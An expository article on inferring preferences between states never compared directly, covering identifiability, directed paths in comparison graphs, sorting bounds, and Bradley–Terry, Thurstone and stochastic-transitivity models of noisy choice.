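# Inferring preferences between states that are never compared directly

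## What the learner observes and what it must infer

Preference learning means working out what someone likes from their choices. The chooser may be a shopper, a commuter, a laboratory animal or a computer program, and the learner may be a person or a program. Economists call it revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. Statisticians have rated players and teams from match results since Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929, and engineers now use much the same mathematics to train language models on human judgements.

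The hardest part of the problem is predicting how someone would choose between two things they have never had to choose between. This is the normal situation, because ten things form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so nobody observes them all. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine learning applications can involve hundreds of thousands of items, often with few comparisons. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses each person's rankings of some pairs of items to infer how they would rank the others.

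### From one action to one ordering

An agent stands at a junction where the left road leads with certainty to state A and the right road to state B. A state is any situation that a choice can lead to and that the agent can like more or less, such as eating at a noodle shop or being home by six. The agent turns left, and the learner records one ordering, A over B.

The learner saw only how the agent moved. To infer a preference ordering from that movement, the learner has to assume that the agent knows where both roads go, that it takes the road to the state it prefers, and that its preferences are the same at this junction as at every other. Without the last assumption, the ordering might still be correct, but the learner could not combine it with anything recorded elsewhere.

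These inferences can fail when the agent is misinformed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents small examples in which an agent walks through a grid of streets to find a meal. In one, the agent takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe while a noodle shop in the same streets is closed. The agent may like the cafe best, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Similarly, if an agent at the junction wrongly believes the left road leads to some state C, its left turn is evidence about how it values C, not A.

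In another case from Evans and colleagues, the agent knows the streets well and eats at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Their model allows for temptation, so an agent may plan to reach the cafe, pass the donut shop on the way, and give in because the donuts are so near. Given that possibility, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. This is only slightly better than even odds, so it doesn't justify confidently reversing the ranking that the visit counts suggest. But it does show how much inferring a preference ordering from actions depends on the assumption that agents choose what they prefer.

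The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists considerable evidence against stable preferences, including the correlation between blood sugar and eating. It also describes a polite dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. The learner can account for some of these cases by describing states in more detail. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" are different states, and Erna may rank them consistently. But the more detailed the descriptions are, the less often any state appears at more than one junction, and the learner has very little basis for connecting a state that appears only once to any other.

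Preferences can be easier to infer when the chooser doesn't know everything. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions on incomplete evidence, where the learner wants to know how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. More uncertainty makes that weighting easier to identify, because someone who always knows the right answer never has to risk one mistake to avoid the other. But the learner must model the uncertainty explicitly. The chooser at the junction faces no uncertainty, and one turn reveals one ordering.

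### Utilities, graphs and features

A utility is a number given to each state so that preferred states have higher numbers. Utilities of 2 for A and 1 for B mean that A is preferred to B, and so do utilities of 50 and −3. A utility function assigns a utility to every state under consideration.

Each observed choice between two states is a comparison. The comparison graph has a point for each state and a line between any two states that the agent has compared. Arrows from winner to loser make it a directed graph, and Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, also label each line with the number of times the pair was compared. If the agent has chosen between A and B and between B and C, no line joins A and C directly, but a path through B connects them. The target pair is the two states that the learner wants to rank but the agent has never compared.

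The learner can also relate states through their features. A feature is a measured property of a state that the learner uses to predict its utility, such as the price of a meal or the length of the walk to it. Suppose the learner predicts each restaurant's utility as a weighted sum of price and distance, with the same two weights for every restaurant. The weights are then shared parameters, meaning that each one affects the predicted utility of many states. When the learner observes a choice between two restaurants, it updates the weights, which also changes the predicted utility of a third restaurant that was not on offer.

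### When a target pair is identifiable

A target pair is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its ranking, meaning that every utility function that fits the data ranks the pair the same way. The pair A and C is not identifiable if two utility functions, u and u′, make the same predictions for every pair the agent has compared, but u(A) > u(C) and u′(A) ≤ u′(C).

The idea of identification comes from statistics and econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of its many variants, asks whether we would know the quantity we are after if we knew the whole population from which the data come. This question comes before any choice of method, because no method can recover a quantity that the full population does not determine. Lewbel also allows the quantity to be as coarse as a sign, and the ranking of A and C is the sign of u(A) − u(C). The learner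 cannot determine the utility function itself, because adding 10 to every utility changes no choice, but it can still learn the ranking despite this ambiguity, since the addition changes no ranking either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, draw the same distinction for reward functions, the numerical scores that define a task for a learning machine. They ask how much ambiguity a source of data leaves, and separately how much of it a given use of the result can tolerate.

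Which functions "fit" depends on which ones the learner considers. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) assume that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two things is never worse than the worse of the two. They treat a preference for one alternative over another as identified only if every convex preference that extends the data ranks them that way. For example, a shopper has chosen ten apples over a loaf of bread, and ten pears over the same loaf, but has never faced a choice between the loaf and a bag of five apples and five pears. Convexity implies that the mixed bag is at least as good as the loaf. Without convexity, the same choices could come from a shopper who hates mixed fruit and would prefer the loaf.

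An assumption can therefore make a previously unidentifiable pair identifiable. If the assumption is false, the pair is still formally identifiable, but the learner may infer the wrong ranking without warning, even with unlimited data.

Quah and Tang adapt a practical test from the economist Hal Varian to find out whether the data force a ranking. They add the opposite ranking to the data and look for a contradiction. The original ranking is forced if there is one and remains open otherwise.

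Having too little data differs from non-identifiability because more data of the same kind fixes it. Suppose an erratic agent chooses A over B six times out of ten. An agent with no preference would choose A six or more times about 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a preference. If the agent chooses A 600 times out of 1,000, indifference is no longer a plausible explanation. Too little data can also produce an infinite estimate. If A wins all of five choices, the best-fitting gap between the two utilities in the usual statistical model is infinite, as Fang and colleagues explain for any item that defeats all its opponents. The estimate becomes finite once B wins a choice. When a target pair is not identifiable, even a million more choices between the pairs already in the record would not help the learner infer the missing preference.

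### Which state, by how much, and how often

Asking what the agent prefers can mean asking which of A and C it prefers, by how much, or how often it would take the road to A if it faced the junction repeatedly. A learner may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

A ranking does not determine how strongly an agent prefers one state to another. If the agent ranks A over B over C, then utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the strength of a preference as something to be measured separately from the ranking, usually through choices between lotteries. How often the agent would choose A depends on how erratic the agent is as well as on what it likes. Two people may prefer tea to coffee by the same margin, yet the careful one orders tea 95 times in 100 and the distracted one 60. Li and Xu point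 out that in their model, multiplying all the utilities and the amount of noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Frequencies can therefore measure a gap in utility only relative to the noise. And if the agent in the donut case prefers the cafe, the option an agent is more likely to choose is not always the one it prefers.

The learner may observe either of two kinds of data. The first is a single reliable ordering for each observed pair of states. The agent would make the same choice every time, so watching it choose again adds nothing, and the record contains only which state it chose. The second is a choice frequency for each pair. For example, the agent might come to the same junction 100 times and turn towards A on 75 of them. If we assume that the agent more often takes what it prefers, a frequency gives an ordering. It also gives a degree, since taking A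 55 times in 100 and taking it 99 times in 100 imply the same ordering but are very different frequencies.

Li and Xu remark that when each question comes up only once, the observed shares of choices don't reliably estimate the underlying probabilities. A single turn at a junction is therefore hard to interpret. A perfectly reliable agent and one that turns left 55% of the time can both produce the entry "A over B", so the learner must decide on other grounds which agent it is observing.

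### Four states and two comparisons

In the most favourable case, the agent is perfectly reliable. Suppose it chooses A over B at one junction and C over D at another, and the learner has to rank A and C. The comparison graph has two separate edges, one joining A to B and the other joining C to D, so no path connects A to C.

| State | Utility under u | Utility under u′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
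| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Both u and u′ rank A above B and C above D, so both fit everything the agent did. But the agent prefers A to C under u and C to A under u′. Varian's test also can't determine the order of A and C, because adding either "A over C" or "C over A" to the record produces no contradiction.

Without ties, four states can be ranked in 24 ways, and six of these rankings agree with the two observed choices: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. A is above C in exactly three of the six, so even a learner who starts by giving all 24 rankings equal weight ends up at fifty-fifty on the target pair. The same learner would be fairly confident that A is above D, since this holds in five of the six. But CDAB fits the agent's behaviour as well as the other five, so the order of A and D is not identifiable either. The five-to-one odds depend on the equal starting weights,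 which nothing in the agent's behaviour supports.

Knowing how often the agent makes each choice does not let the learner rank A against C. Suppose a less reliable agent takes A over B 75% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, and these percentages depend only on the difference between the two utilities at each junction. Adding the same constant to the utilities of C and D leaves both percentages unchanged, but can put C above or below A, depending on the constant. *ChoiceRank* (2016), which infers preferences from the traffic through a network, contains a short proof of the general result that if no comparison links two groups of items, rescaling all the parameters of one group does not affect how well the model fits. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) traces the observation to a 1957 paper by Ford.

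A program may well return an answer anyway. Fang and colleagues mention a common way to guarantee a unique estimate, which is to add a small penalty on large utilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice) equal the difference in utility. Adding the penalty to this model centres each pair on zero, so A and B come out near 0.55 and −0.55, C and D come out near 1.10 and −1.10, and the program ranks C over A. That ranking is an artefact of the centring. A learner who set both A and C to zero and measured B and D from there would fit the same percentages and report a tie between A and C.

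This situation can easily arise by accident. *ResponseRank* (2025), which is about training language models from human judgements, describes a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. If the trained model then scores a poem against a program, those judgements provide no basis for the score. To rank A against C, the learner needs either a choice between a member of one pair and a member of the other, or an assumption that links the utilities of A and C. Shared parameters can create this link. Li and Xu give an example with this same graph, four alternatives and two separate lines, in which the alternatives' features and the two choice frequencies are enough to determine every utility difference.

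## Reliable choices: inference by chains of orderings

When the agent is perfectly reliable and there are no features, the learner can rely only on transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose for now that the agent ranks all the states without ties and always chooses according to this ranking. In the directed comparison graph, arrows point from winner to loser, and a directed path is a series of arrows in which each starts where the previous one ends, such as A over B, B over D and D over C.

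### The directed-path condition

The agent's recorded choices determine how it ranks A and C exactly when a directed path leads from one to the other. Without such a path, either ranking is consistent with those choices.

Half of this is easy to prove. Each arrow is a step down in utility, so if a path leads from A through B and D to C, every utility function that fits the record has u(A) > u(B) > u(D) > u(C). *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) calls a relation "derived" if it follows through intermediate items, and "direct" otherwise.

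For the other half, suppose that no directed path leads from A to C or from C to A. The learner can build a complete order that has C above A and still fits the record:

1. Put C in an upper group, together with every state that has a directed path to C. Put all the other states in a lower group. A belongs in the lower group, because it has no path to C.
2. No arrow runs from the lower group to the upper one. If a state x had beaten some y in the upper group, x would have a path through y to C, and would be in the upper group itself.
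3. Within each group, pick a state that no remaining state in the group has beaten, write it down, remove it and repeat. Such a state always exists. Otherwise the learner could keep stepping back from loser to winner until it returned to a state it had already visited, and a strict ranking allows no such cycle.
4. Place the upper group's list above the lower group's.

Every arrow points down the combined list, so the list agrees with every observed choice. Repeating the steps with A and C exchanged gives a second complete order, this time with A above C. Either list becomes a utility function if the top state is assigned the number n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1. For the earlier record of A over B and C over D, the procedure can produce CABD and then ABCD, two of the six orders that fit.

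Varian's test gives the same result. Adding "C over A" to the record causes a contradiction only if it completes a cycle with an existing path from A to C.

A chain of comparisons ranks the two states at its ends only if all its arrows point the same way. If the agent chose B over A and B over C, the comparison graph connects A to C through B, but both arrows lead away from B, so we can't infer from these choices how the agent ranks A and C.

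### A chain and a star

Seven states form 21 pairs. If an agent chooses between the states in six of those pairs, the learner has no direct comparison for the other 15. How many of those 15 it can rank depends on which six pairs the agent compared and which state it chose in each.

In a chain, S1 beats S2, S2 beats S3, and so on down to S7. A directed path joins any two states, so the six choices determine the preference in all 15 pairs that were never compared directly.

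In a star, one state beats all the others. Imagine a diner who has picked the noodle soup over each of six other dishes, and one day the soup runs out. No arrow leaves any of the other dishes, so no path joins any two of them and the record settles none of the 15 pairs. The six dishes can stand below the soup in 6! = 720 different orders, and any given dish is above any other in exactly half of these. (If the diner sometimes passed up the soup, how often it won against each dish could be informative, but a reliable diner never does.)

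The same six questions would have been more useful if the soup had lost to three dishes and beaten the other three. Each of the three winners would then have a path through the soup to each of the three losers, which would settle nine pairs. Similarly, comparing S1 with S2, S2 with S3 and so on gives a chain through all seven only if all the arrows point the same way. If they alternate, so that S1 and S3 both beat S2, S3 and S5 both beat S4, and S5 and S7 both beat S6, no two arrows join into a longer path.

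| Result of the six choices | Unseen pairs settled | Complete orders that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 15 | 1 |
| One state beats three and loses to three | 9 | 36 |
| Arrows alternate along a line | 0 | 272 |
| One state beats the other six | 0 | 720 |

The alternating line rules out far more orders than the star does, but it doesn't settle any target pair either. A learner with no prior knowledge is unlikely to get a chain from six questions fixed in advance, because it would have to line up the states in their true order or its reverse, which are 2 of the 5,040 possible orders.

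### Neighbours in the true order

If two states are next to each other in the agent's ranking, only a direct comparison can determine their order. Inferring it would require a directed path through a third state, which would have to rank between them, and no state does. Swapping the two states in the ranking would also leave the outcome of every other comparison unchanged, so those outcomes are consistent with either order.

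To settle the whole order, the record must contain all n − 1 pairs of neighbours. Those comparisons are enough because they form a chain, but the learner doesn't know which pairs are neighbours until it knows the order. Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (2024), in *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, show that a learner that fixes its comparisons in advance must include every pair to be certain of the order. Asking for rankings of larger groups reduces the number of questions, though each pair must still appear in some group. For example, with seven states, seven well-chosen groups of three cover all 21 pairs exactly once.

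Most learners can't choose which pairs appear in the record. Suppose each pair appears independently with probability q. The record then determines the whole order of n states with probability q^(n−1), because all n − 1 pairs of neighbours in the order have to appear. For seven states and q = 0.5, this probability is 1 in 64, even though the record contains half of all pairs on average. For a hundred states, q would have to be about 0.993 to give the learner an even chance of determining the order.

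The learner can settle an unseen pair much more often than this if the two states are far apart in the ordering. With seven states and q = 0.5, it can never settle an unseen pair of neighbours. For an unseen pair two places apart, it needs both comparisons with the state in between, which it has 25% of the time. But many possible chains of comparisons link the best state to the worst, and if that pair is unseen, at least one chain is complete about 86% of the time. On average, 10.5 pairs are unseen, and the learner can settle a little over a third of them. It could therefore be quite good at telling excellent states from terrible ones but unable to rank two similar states it has never seen compared.

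### Choosing the comparisons

A learner needs far fewer comparisons if it can choose each one after seeing the previous answers. Seven states have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, and the learner must be able to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so twelve comparisons can produce at most 2^12 = 4,096 different records. At least two orders would share a record, and the learner couldn't know which was the agent's. In the worst case it therefore needs at least 13 comparisons, which allow 8,192 records.

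Thirteen comparisons are also enough. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that the counting bound, log₂ n! rounded up, is exact for every n up to 11, and that a sorting method published by Ford and Johnson in 1959 achieves it. For larger sets the bound can be slightly too low. For 16 elements it is 45 comparisons, but Stober and Weiß showed by computer search that the minimum is 46.

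The 13 comparisons must include the six pairs of neighbours, so in effect the learner uses the other seven to find out which pairs those are. The share of pairs that the learner must compare falls as the number of states grows. For a thousand states, the counting bound is 8,530 comparisons, under 2% of the 499,500 pairs, and ordinary sorting methods come close to it. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, find a similar gap when the learner also knows each object's position in a d-dimensional space. If comparisons are chosen at random, the number needed to rank n objects still grows with the square of n, while a learner that uses earlier results to choose each comparison needs only about d log n on average.

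Comparisons that someone else has already made may not save much work. *Sorting under Partial Information with Optimal Preprocessing Time via Unified Bound Heaps* (2026) traces the problem of sorting when some orderings are already known to Michael Fredman's work of 1976. The number of further comparisons needed depends on how many complete orders are still possible. After the star, 720 orders remain. Nine comparisons can distinguish at most 2^9 = 512 orders, so the learner needs at least ten more. The total is then at least 16, three more than if the learner had chosen every comparison itself.

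Ideally the next comparison would halve the number of remaining orders, but sometimes none does. If the record contains only A over B, and C is a third state, the orders ABC, ACB and CAB remain, and even the best comparison may leave two of them. According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, whatever the learner has seen so far, some comparison will leave at most two thirds of the orders, whichever way it turns out. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (2026) lists the proved cases, which include all sets of up to 14 elements. The guarantee therefore holds for our seven states, although the conjecture is still open for finite sets in general.

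Some comparisons may also be impossible to arrange. Kuszmaul and Narayanan (2021), in *Stochastic and Worst-Case Generalized Sorting Revisited*, study a learner that can compare only certain pairs. They assume that these include every pair of neighbours in the true order, since otherwise the learner couldn't complete the order. Under the same assumption, Behnezhad and Ferrante (2026), in *Generalized Sorting via Four-Cycles*, reduce the number of comparisons from roughly n^(3/2) to roughly n^(4/3).

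Their method gets extra information when a comparison has an unexpected result. Suppose the learner expects u to beat v, but v beats u. If it also finds that a beats v and u beats b, then there is a directed path from a through v and u to b, and it can rank a above b without comparing them directly. In a dense graph, one unexpected result can complete many such paths. But when choices are recorded outside an experiment, the agent may not have faced all the pairs of neighbours.

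### Ties and cycles

An agent that likes A and B equally still has to choose one of them at a junction. If ties are possible, choosing A over B shows only that A is at least as good as B, and a chain of choices from A to C shows only that A is at least as good as C. Forced choices alone can then never establish a strict preference, because a utility function that gives every state the same number fits any record of choices, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. Gorno (2019) also finds, in *Revealed preference and identification*, that preferences are much harder to recover when the learner sees only some of the options that the agent considers best.

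Letting the agent report ties solves this problem. The learner can merge tied states into a single point on the graph, and any path with at least one strict win then gives a strict ranking.

If the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no strict ranking fits these choices, and step 3 of the construction above fails because each state has lost to another. If the agent can be indifferent, the cycle means that it likes all three equally. If it can't, one of the learner's assumptions is false. The agent may have made a mistake or changed its mind, or the record may mix the choices of several people. The definition of identifiability can't determine how A and C compare in this case, because when no utility function fits, it is trivially true both that every fitting function ranks A above C and that every one ranks C above A.

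Checking each pair for reversals won't reveal the problem, since no pair in the cycle has one. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) separates this pairwise consistency from the stronger requirement that all the choices fit one ordering. Even a record that meets the stronger requirement may fit many orderings, as the star does.

One way to deal with a cycle is to look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. For this cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one choice, and the other three contradict two. The three tied rankings don't all agree on the order of any pair. To decide between them, the learner would need repeated choices or choices involving other states.

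### Recovering a preference over infinitely many states

Economists often study preferences over things that vary continuously, such as amounts of food or sums of money, so no finite record can include every state. Chambers and colleagues imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob one pair of alternatives after another. They ask whether the preferences that fit his choices get closer to his true preference as the record grows.

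They prove that this happens under certain conditions. The alternatives Alice uses must come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and she must eventually offer every pair of the ones she uses. She must also consider only preferences that are "locally strict", which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. The set of preferences she considers must be closed, meaning that no sequence of preferences in it converges to one outside it. They also assume that Bob's preference is continuous, so his choices between some amounts give Alice information about nearby amounts she never offered.

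If the set is not closed, Alice can keep collecting choices forever and still be wrong about an alternative she never offers. Suppose Bob prefers larger amounts between 0 and 1, and Alice has tested 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. His choices fit a utility function that rises from 0 to 1, but they also fit one that starts at 1 for an amount of zero, falls to 0 at an amount of 0.05 and then climbs back to 1. Under the second function, receiving nothing is as good as receiving the largest amount. If Alice tests smaller amounts, a function with a dip closer to zero can still fit. A rule that more is always better would exclude functions with such a dip, and Chambers and colleagues show that several standard economic models, including common models of choice between lotteries, satisfy their conditions.

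The result extends to cases where Bob makes mistakes. Alice then picks, from the set of preferences she is considering, the one that contradicts the fewest of his choices. This estimate also converges to the truth if she draws pairs at random from the whole range, Bob is almost never indifferent between the two options, and he is always more likely to choose the one he prefers.

A learner needs much less data if it only has to predict most choices correctly. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proves that the number of examples needed to learn the choices of someone who follows a ranking of N alternatives grows only in proportion to N. Learning here means probably being right about most new choices from the same source. The guarantee covers only the kinds of choices that source produces. If the noodle soup is the diner's favorite and is on every menu, a learner can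 predict all her orders without knowing which other dish she would choose if the soup were unavailable.

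## Choices that vary: what frequencies reveal

A diner who orders the noodle soup every day gives the learner no way to rank the other six dishes. Suppose instead that she chooses the soup over the salad 75% of the time and over the curry 60% of the time. She passes up the soup more often for the curry than for the salad, which suggests that she prefers the curry to the salad, even though she has never chosen between those two. Whether the learner can rely on this inference depends on what it assumes about how utilities produce choice frequencies.

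### Odds multiply along a path

In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds equal differences in utility, so the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

Dividing the probability of choosing A over B by the probability of the opposite choice gives the odds, exp(u(A) − u(B)), so the log-odds are u(A) − u(B). On a path from A through B to C, the learner adds the log-odds for the two steps, u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(C). The utility of B cancels, which leaves u(A) − u(C), the log-odds of choosing A over C. Multiplying the odds for the two steps gives the corresponding odds.

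Suppose the agent takes A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The odds are 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5, so the agent should take A over C in 4.5 out of 5.5 choices, or about 82%. Equivalently, the learner can add the log-odds, which gives 1.099 + 0.405 = 1.504. When it follows a link from the state chosen less often to the one chosen more often, it subtracts that link's log-odds instead. The learner can therefore use any path of comparisons between A and C, whereas with a reliable agent it needed a directed path from A to C.

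*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects justifications for the model, including Thomas Jech's argument for multiplying the odds. In his argument, A and C can be compared only through B, and in each round the agent chooses once between A and B and once between B and C. A wins the round if A beats B and B beats C, C wins if both choices go the other way, and any other round is discarded. With the frequencies above, A wins 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of rounds and C wins 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, so the odds of A over C are again 4.5. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare two teams that have not met, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. The method discards 45% of the rounds, and a direct choice between A and C need not have the same odds as the rounds it keeps.

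I. J. Good gave the converse argument in 1955. If odds multiply for every three states, there must be utilities whose differences equal the log-odds, so assuming that odds multiply amounts to assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

### Gaussian noise

L. L. Thurstone had proposed a different model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Each time the agent considers a state, it forms an impression of how good the state is. These impressions vary around the state's utility in a bell curve, and the agent picks the state that makes the better impression at that moment. This gives

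u(A) − u(B) = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B),

where x is the choice frequency converted to standard deviations of a bell curve (0.67 for 75%), σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. If the square root is the same for every pair, the values of x add along a path, just as log-odds do in the Bradley–Terry model. For our chain, 0.674 + 0.253 = 0.928, and the agent should take A over C 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% under Bradley–Terry.

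Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly, but their predictions diverge on long paths. If each of five states beats the next 75% of the time, the last state should beat the first about once in 82 choices under Bradley–Terry and once in 287 under Gaussian noise.

The two models can rank the same two states differently. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats D 90% of the time and D beats B 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of beating B are 99 for A and 9 × 9 = 81 for C, so the agent should choose A over C 55% of the time. Under Gaussian noise, A is 2.33 units above B and C is 2.56 units above B, so the agent should choose C over A 59% of the time. Both models fit the three observed frequencies exactly, as they would for any three comparisons that form no loop, so more data on these pairs would never show which model is right. The preference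 between A and C is identifiable under either model, but its direction depends on which model is assumed. This example relies on extreme frequencies and two states that are close in utility, so for most pairs the choice of model matters little.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The learner can also assume only strong stochastic transitivity, without assuming a specific noise distribution. This condition says that if the agent takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it takes A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Fang and colleagues note that a broad family of models based on utility differences satisfies it, including the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models. In our chain, it implies only that the agent takes A over C at least 75% of the time.

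The diner takes the soup over the salad 75% of the time (odds of 3) and over the curry 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). Under Bradley–Terry, she should therefore take the curry over the salad with odds of 3 / 1.5 = 2, or two times in three. Strong stochastic transitivity alone implies that she takes the curry over the salad more than half the time. If she took the salad at least half the time, she would have to take the soup over the curry at least 75% of the time, because she takes the soup over the salad that often, but she takes it only 60% of the time. The same condition rules out her taking the curry over the salad more than 75% of the time. Since she usually takes the soup over the curry, she would then have to take the soup over the salad more than 75% of the time too.

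This is easier to see from an equivalent definition, in which a better state wins at least as often as a worse one against any fixed opponent. *To stay discovered* (2018) includes a proof of the equivalence. In a star, all the states except the central one face the same opponent, so their results against it put them in order.

Moderate and weak stochastic transitivity are weaker conditions. The moderate condition requires A to beat C at least as often as the preferred option wins in the closer of the two observed pairs, and the weak condition requires A to beat C at least half the time.

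| Assumption | Chain: how often A beats C | Star: how often C beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 82% | 67% |
| Gaussian noise, equal for all pairs | 82% | 66% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% | more than 50%, at most 75% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% | at least 40% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | anything |

Only the first three assumptions let us infer the preferences that were not compared directly in the star. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the moderate and weak conditions are also too loose for a learner to estimate choice probabilities meaningfully.

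Even strong stochastic transitivity helps only if the frequencies differ. Suppose the agent takes the better of any two states exactly 75% of the time, however far apart they are. These choices satisfy the condition, but the best state beats each of the other six 75% of the time, so all 720 orders below it remain possible, as they did for the reliable diner. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of noise to show that a connected graph can leave choice probabilities undetermined even with unlimited data on every link. The problem is worst when the graph contains a large set of states that the agent has never compared with one another, such as the outer points of a star.

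Their result allows for the least favourable placement of states in the graph. Pananjady and colleagues show that good estimates are possible on many commonly used graphs if the states are placed at random. But a learner that relies on choices made outside an experiment usually can't control the placement.

### Two conditions on the graph

The Bradley–Terry model involves two easily confused conditions, one about which pairs the agent has compared and the other about which states it chose in those comparisons.

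If the comparison graph is connected, so that a path joins any two states, every utility difference is identifiable. The direction of the wins doesn't matter. With unlimited data, the learner would know the log-odds on each link and could add them along any path to get the utility difference between its endpoints.

With a finite record, the learner estimates the utilities by finding those that make the observed choices most probable. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that this estimate is finite and unique exactly when the wins are strongly connected, meaning that however we split the states into two non-empty groups, some state in each group has beaten some state in the other. Equivalently, a directed path of wins leads from every state to every other. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021) state both forms of this condition in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*.

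For a reliable agent, directed paths from A to C and from C to A would contradict each other. The Bradley–Terry estimate needs paths in both directions between every pair of states, because the learner measures the size of a utility gap by how often the agent chooses the worse state.

Ford's condition can fail on a connected graph because the agent almost always chooses one state over another. If the agent chooses A over B 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it chooses A in all of the first 100 choices. The estimated gap between A and B would then be infinite. If the agent also chose C over B every time, C would be infinitely far above B too, and the record would not determine how A compares with C. More choices would fix this. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, note that for a fixed set of states, the estimate converges to the true utilities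 if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every link keeps growing.

### One bridge between two groups

One comparison can join two separate pieces of the graph. In the earlier example, the agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, and the learner can't rank A against C. If the agent also compares A with D, the odds for that pair, combined with the odds within each piece, determine the odds for all four pairs that cross between the pieces.

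| Pair | If A beats D 80% of the time | If A beats D 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 80% | 95% |
| A over C | 31% | 68% |
| B over D | 57% | 86% |
| B over C | 13% | 41% |

An error in the log-odds between A and D shifts the log-odds of all four pairs by the same amount. The ranking of A and C reverses when the frequency of choosing A over D passes 90%. If the agent has chosen A over D in 8 of 10 choices, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 46% to 95%, so the learner can't tell which column of the table is right.

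A single choice across the bridge connects the graph but doesn't satisfy Ford's condition. If the agent chose A over D once and made no other choice between the groups, the most probable utilities put A and B infinitely far above C and D. The estimate is finite only if each group has won at least once against the other, although these wins can involve different pairs.

The same problem can affect much larger datasets. If one link joins a group of 50 poems to a group of 50 computer programs, all 2,500 rankings of a poem against a program depend on that link. Li and colleagues call such places bottlenecks, and their bound on the estimation error grows as the graph becomes less well connected.

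### Effective resistance

The learner can calculate how uncertain an indirect comparison is by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the estimated log-odds on that link, approximately 1/(np(1 − p)) for n choices with frequency p. The variance of the indirect comparison is the effective resistance between the two states, which is the resistance of the whole circuit measured between them.

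Resistors in series add up. In the chain from A through B to C, with 100 choices on each link, the resistances are

- 1/(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.053 between A and B;
- 1/(100 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.042 between B and C.

The total is 0.095, and its square root, about 0.31, is the standard error of the A–C log-odds, which we estimated at 1.50. A 95% interval runs from about 0.90 to 2.11, so the agent should choose A over C between 71% and 89% of the time. The learner can be confident that the agent prefers A, but not about how often it would choose A. If the agent compared A and C directly 100 times instead, the standard error would be about 0.26. The variances of the direct estimate and the estimate through B combine like resistances in parallel, so using both would lower the standard error to 0.20.

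The simplest version of the calculation gives every comparison a resistance of one, whatever its outcome. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) uses it for people who judge how strongly they prefer one option to another. When the graph has no loops, the resistance between two states is the number of links on the path between them. An extra comparison never increases any resistance. Comparing two states directly reduces the resistance R between them more than any other single comparison would, to R/(1 + R). For the ends of our chain, it falls from 2 to 2/3.

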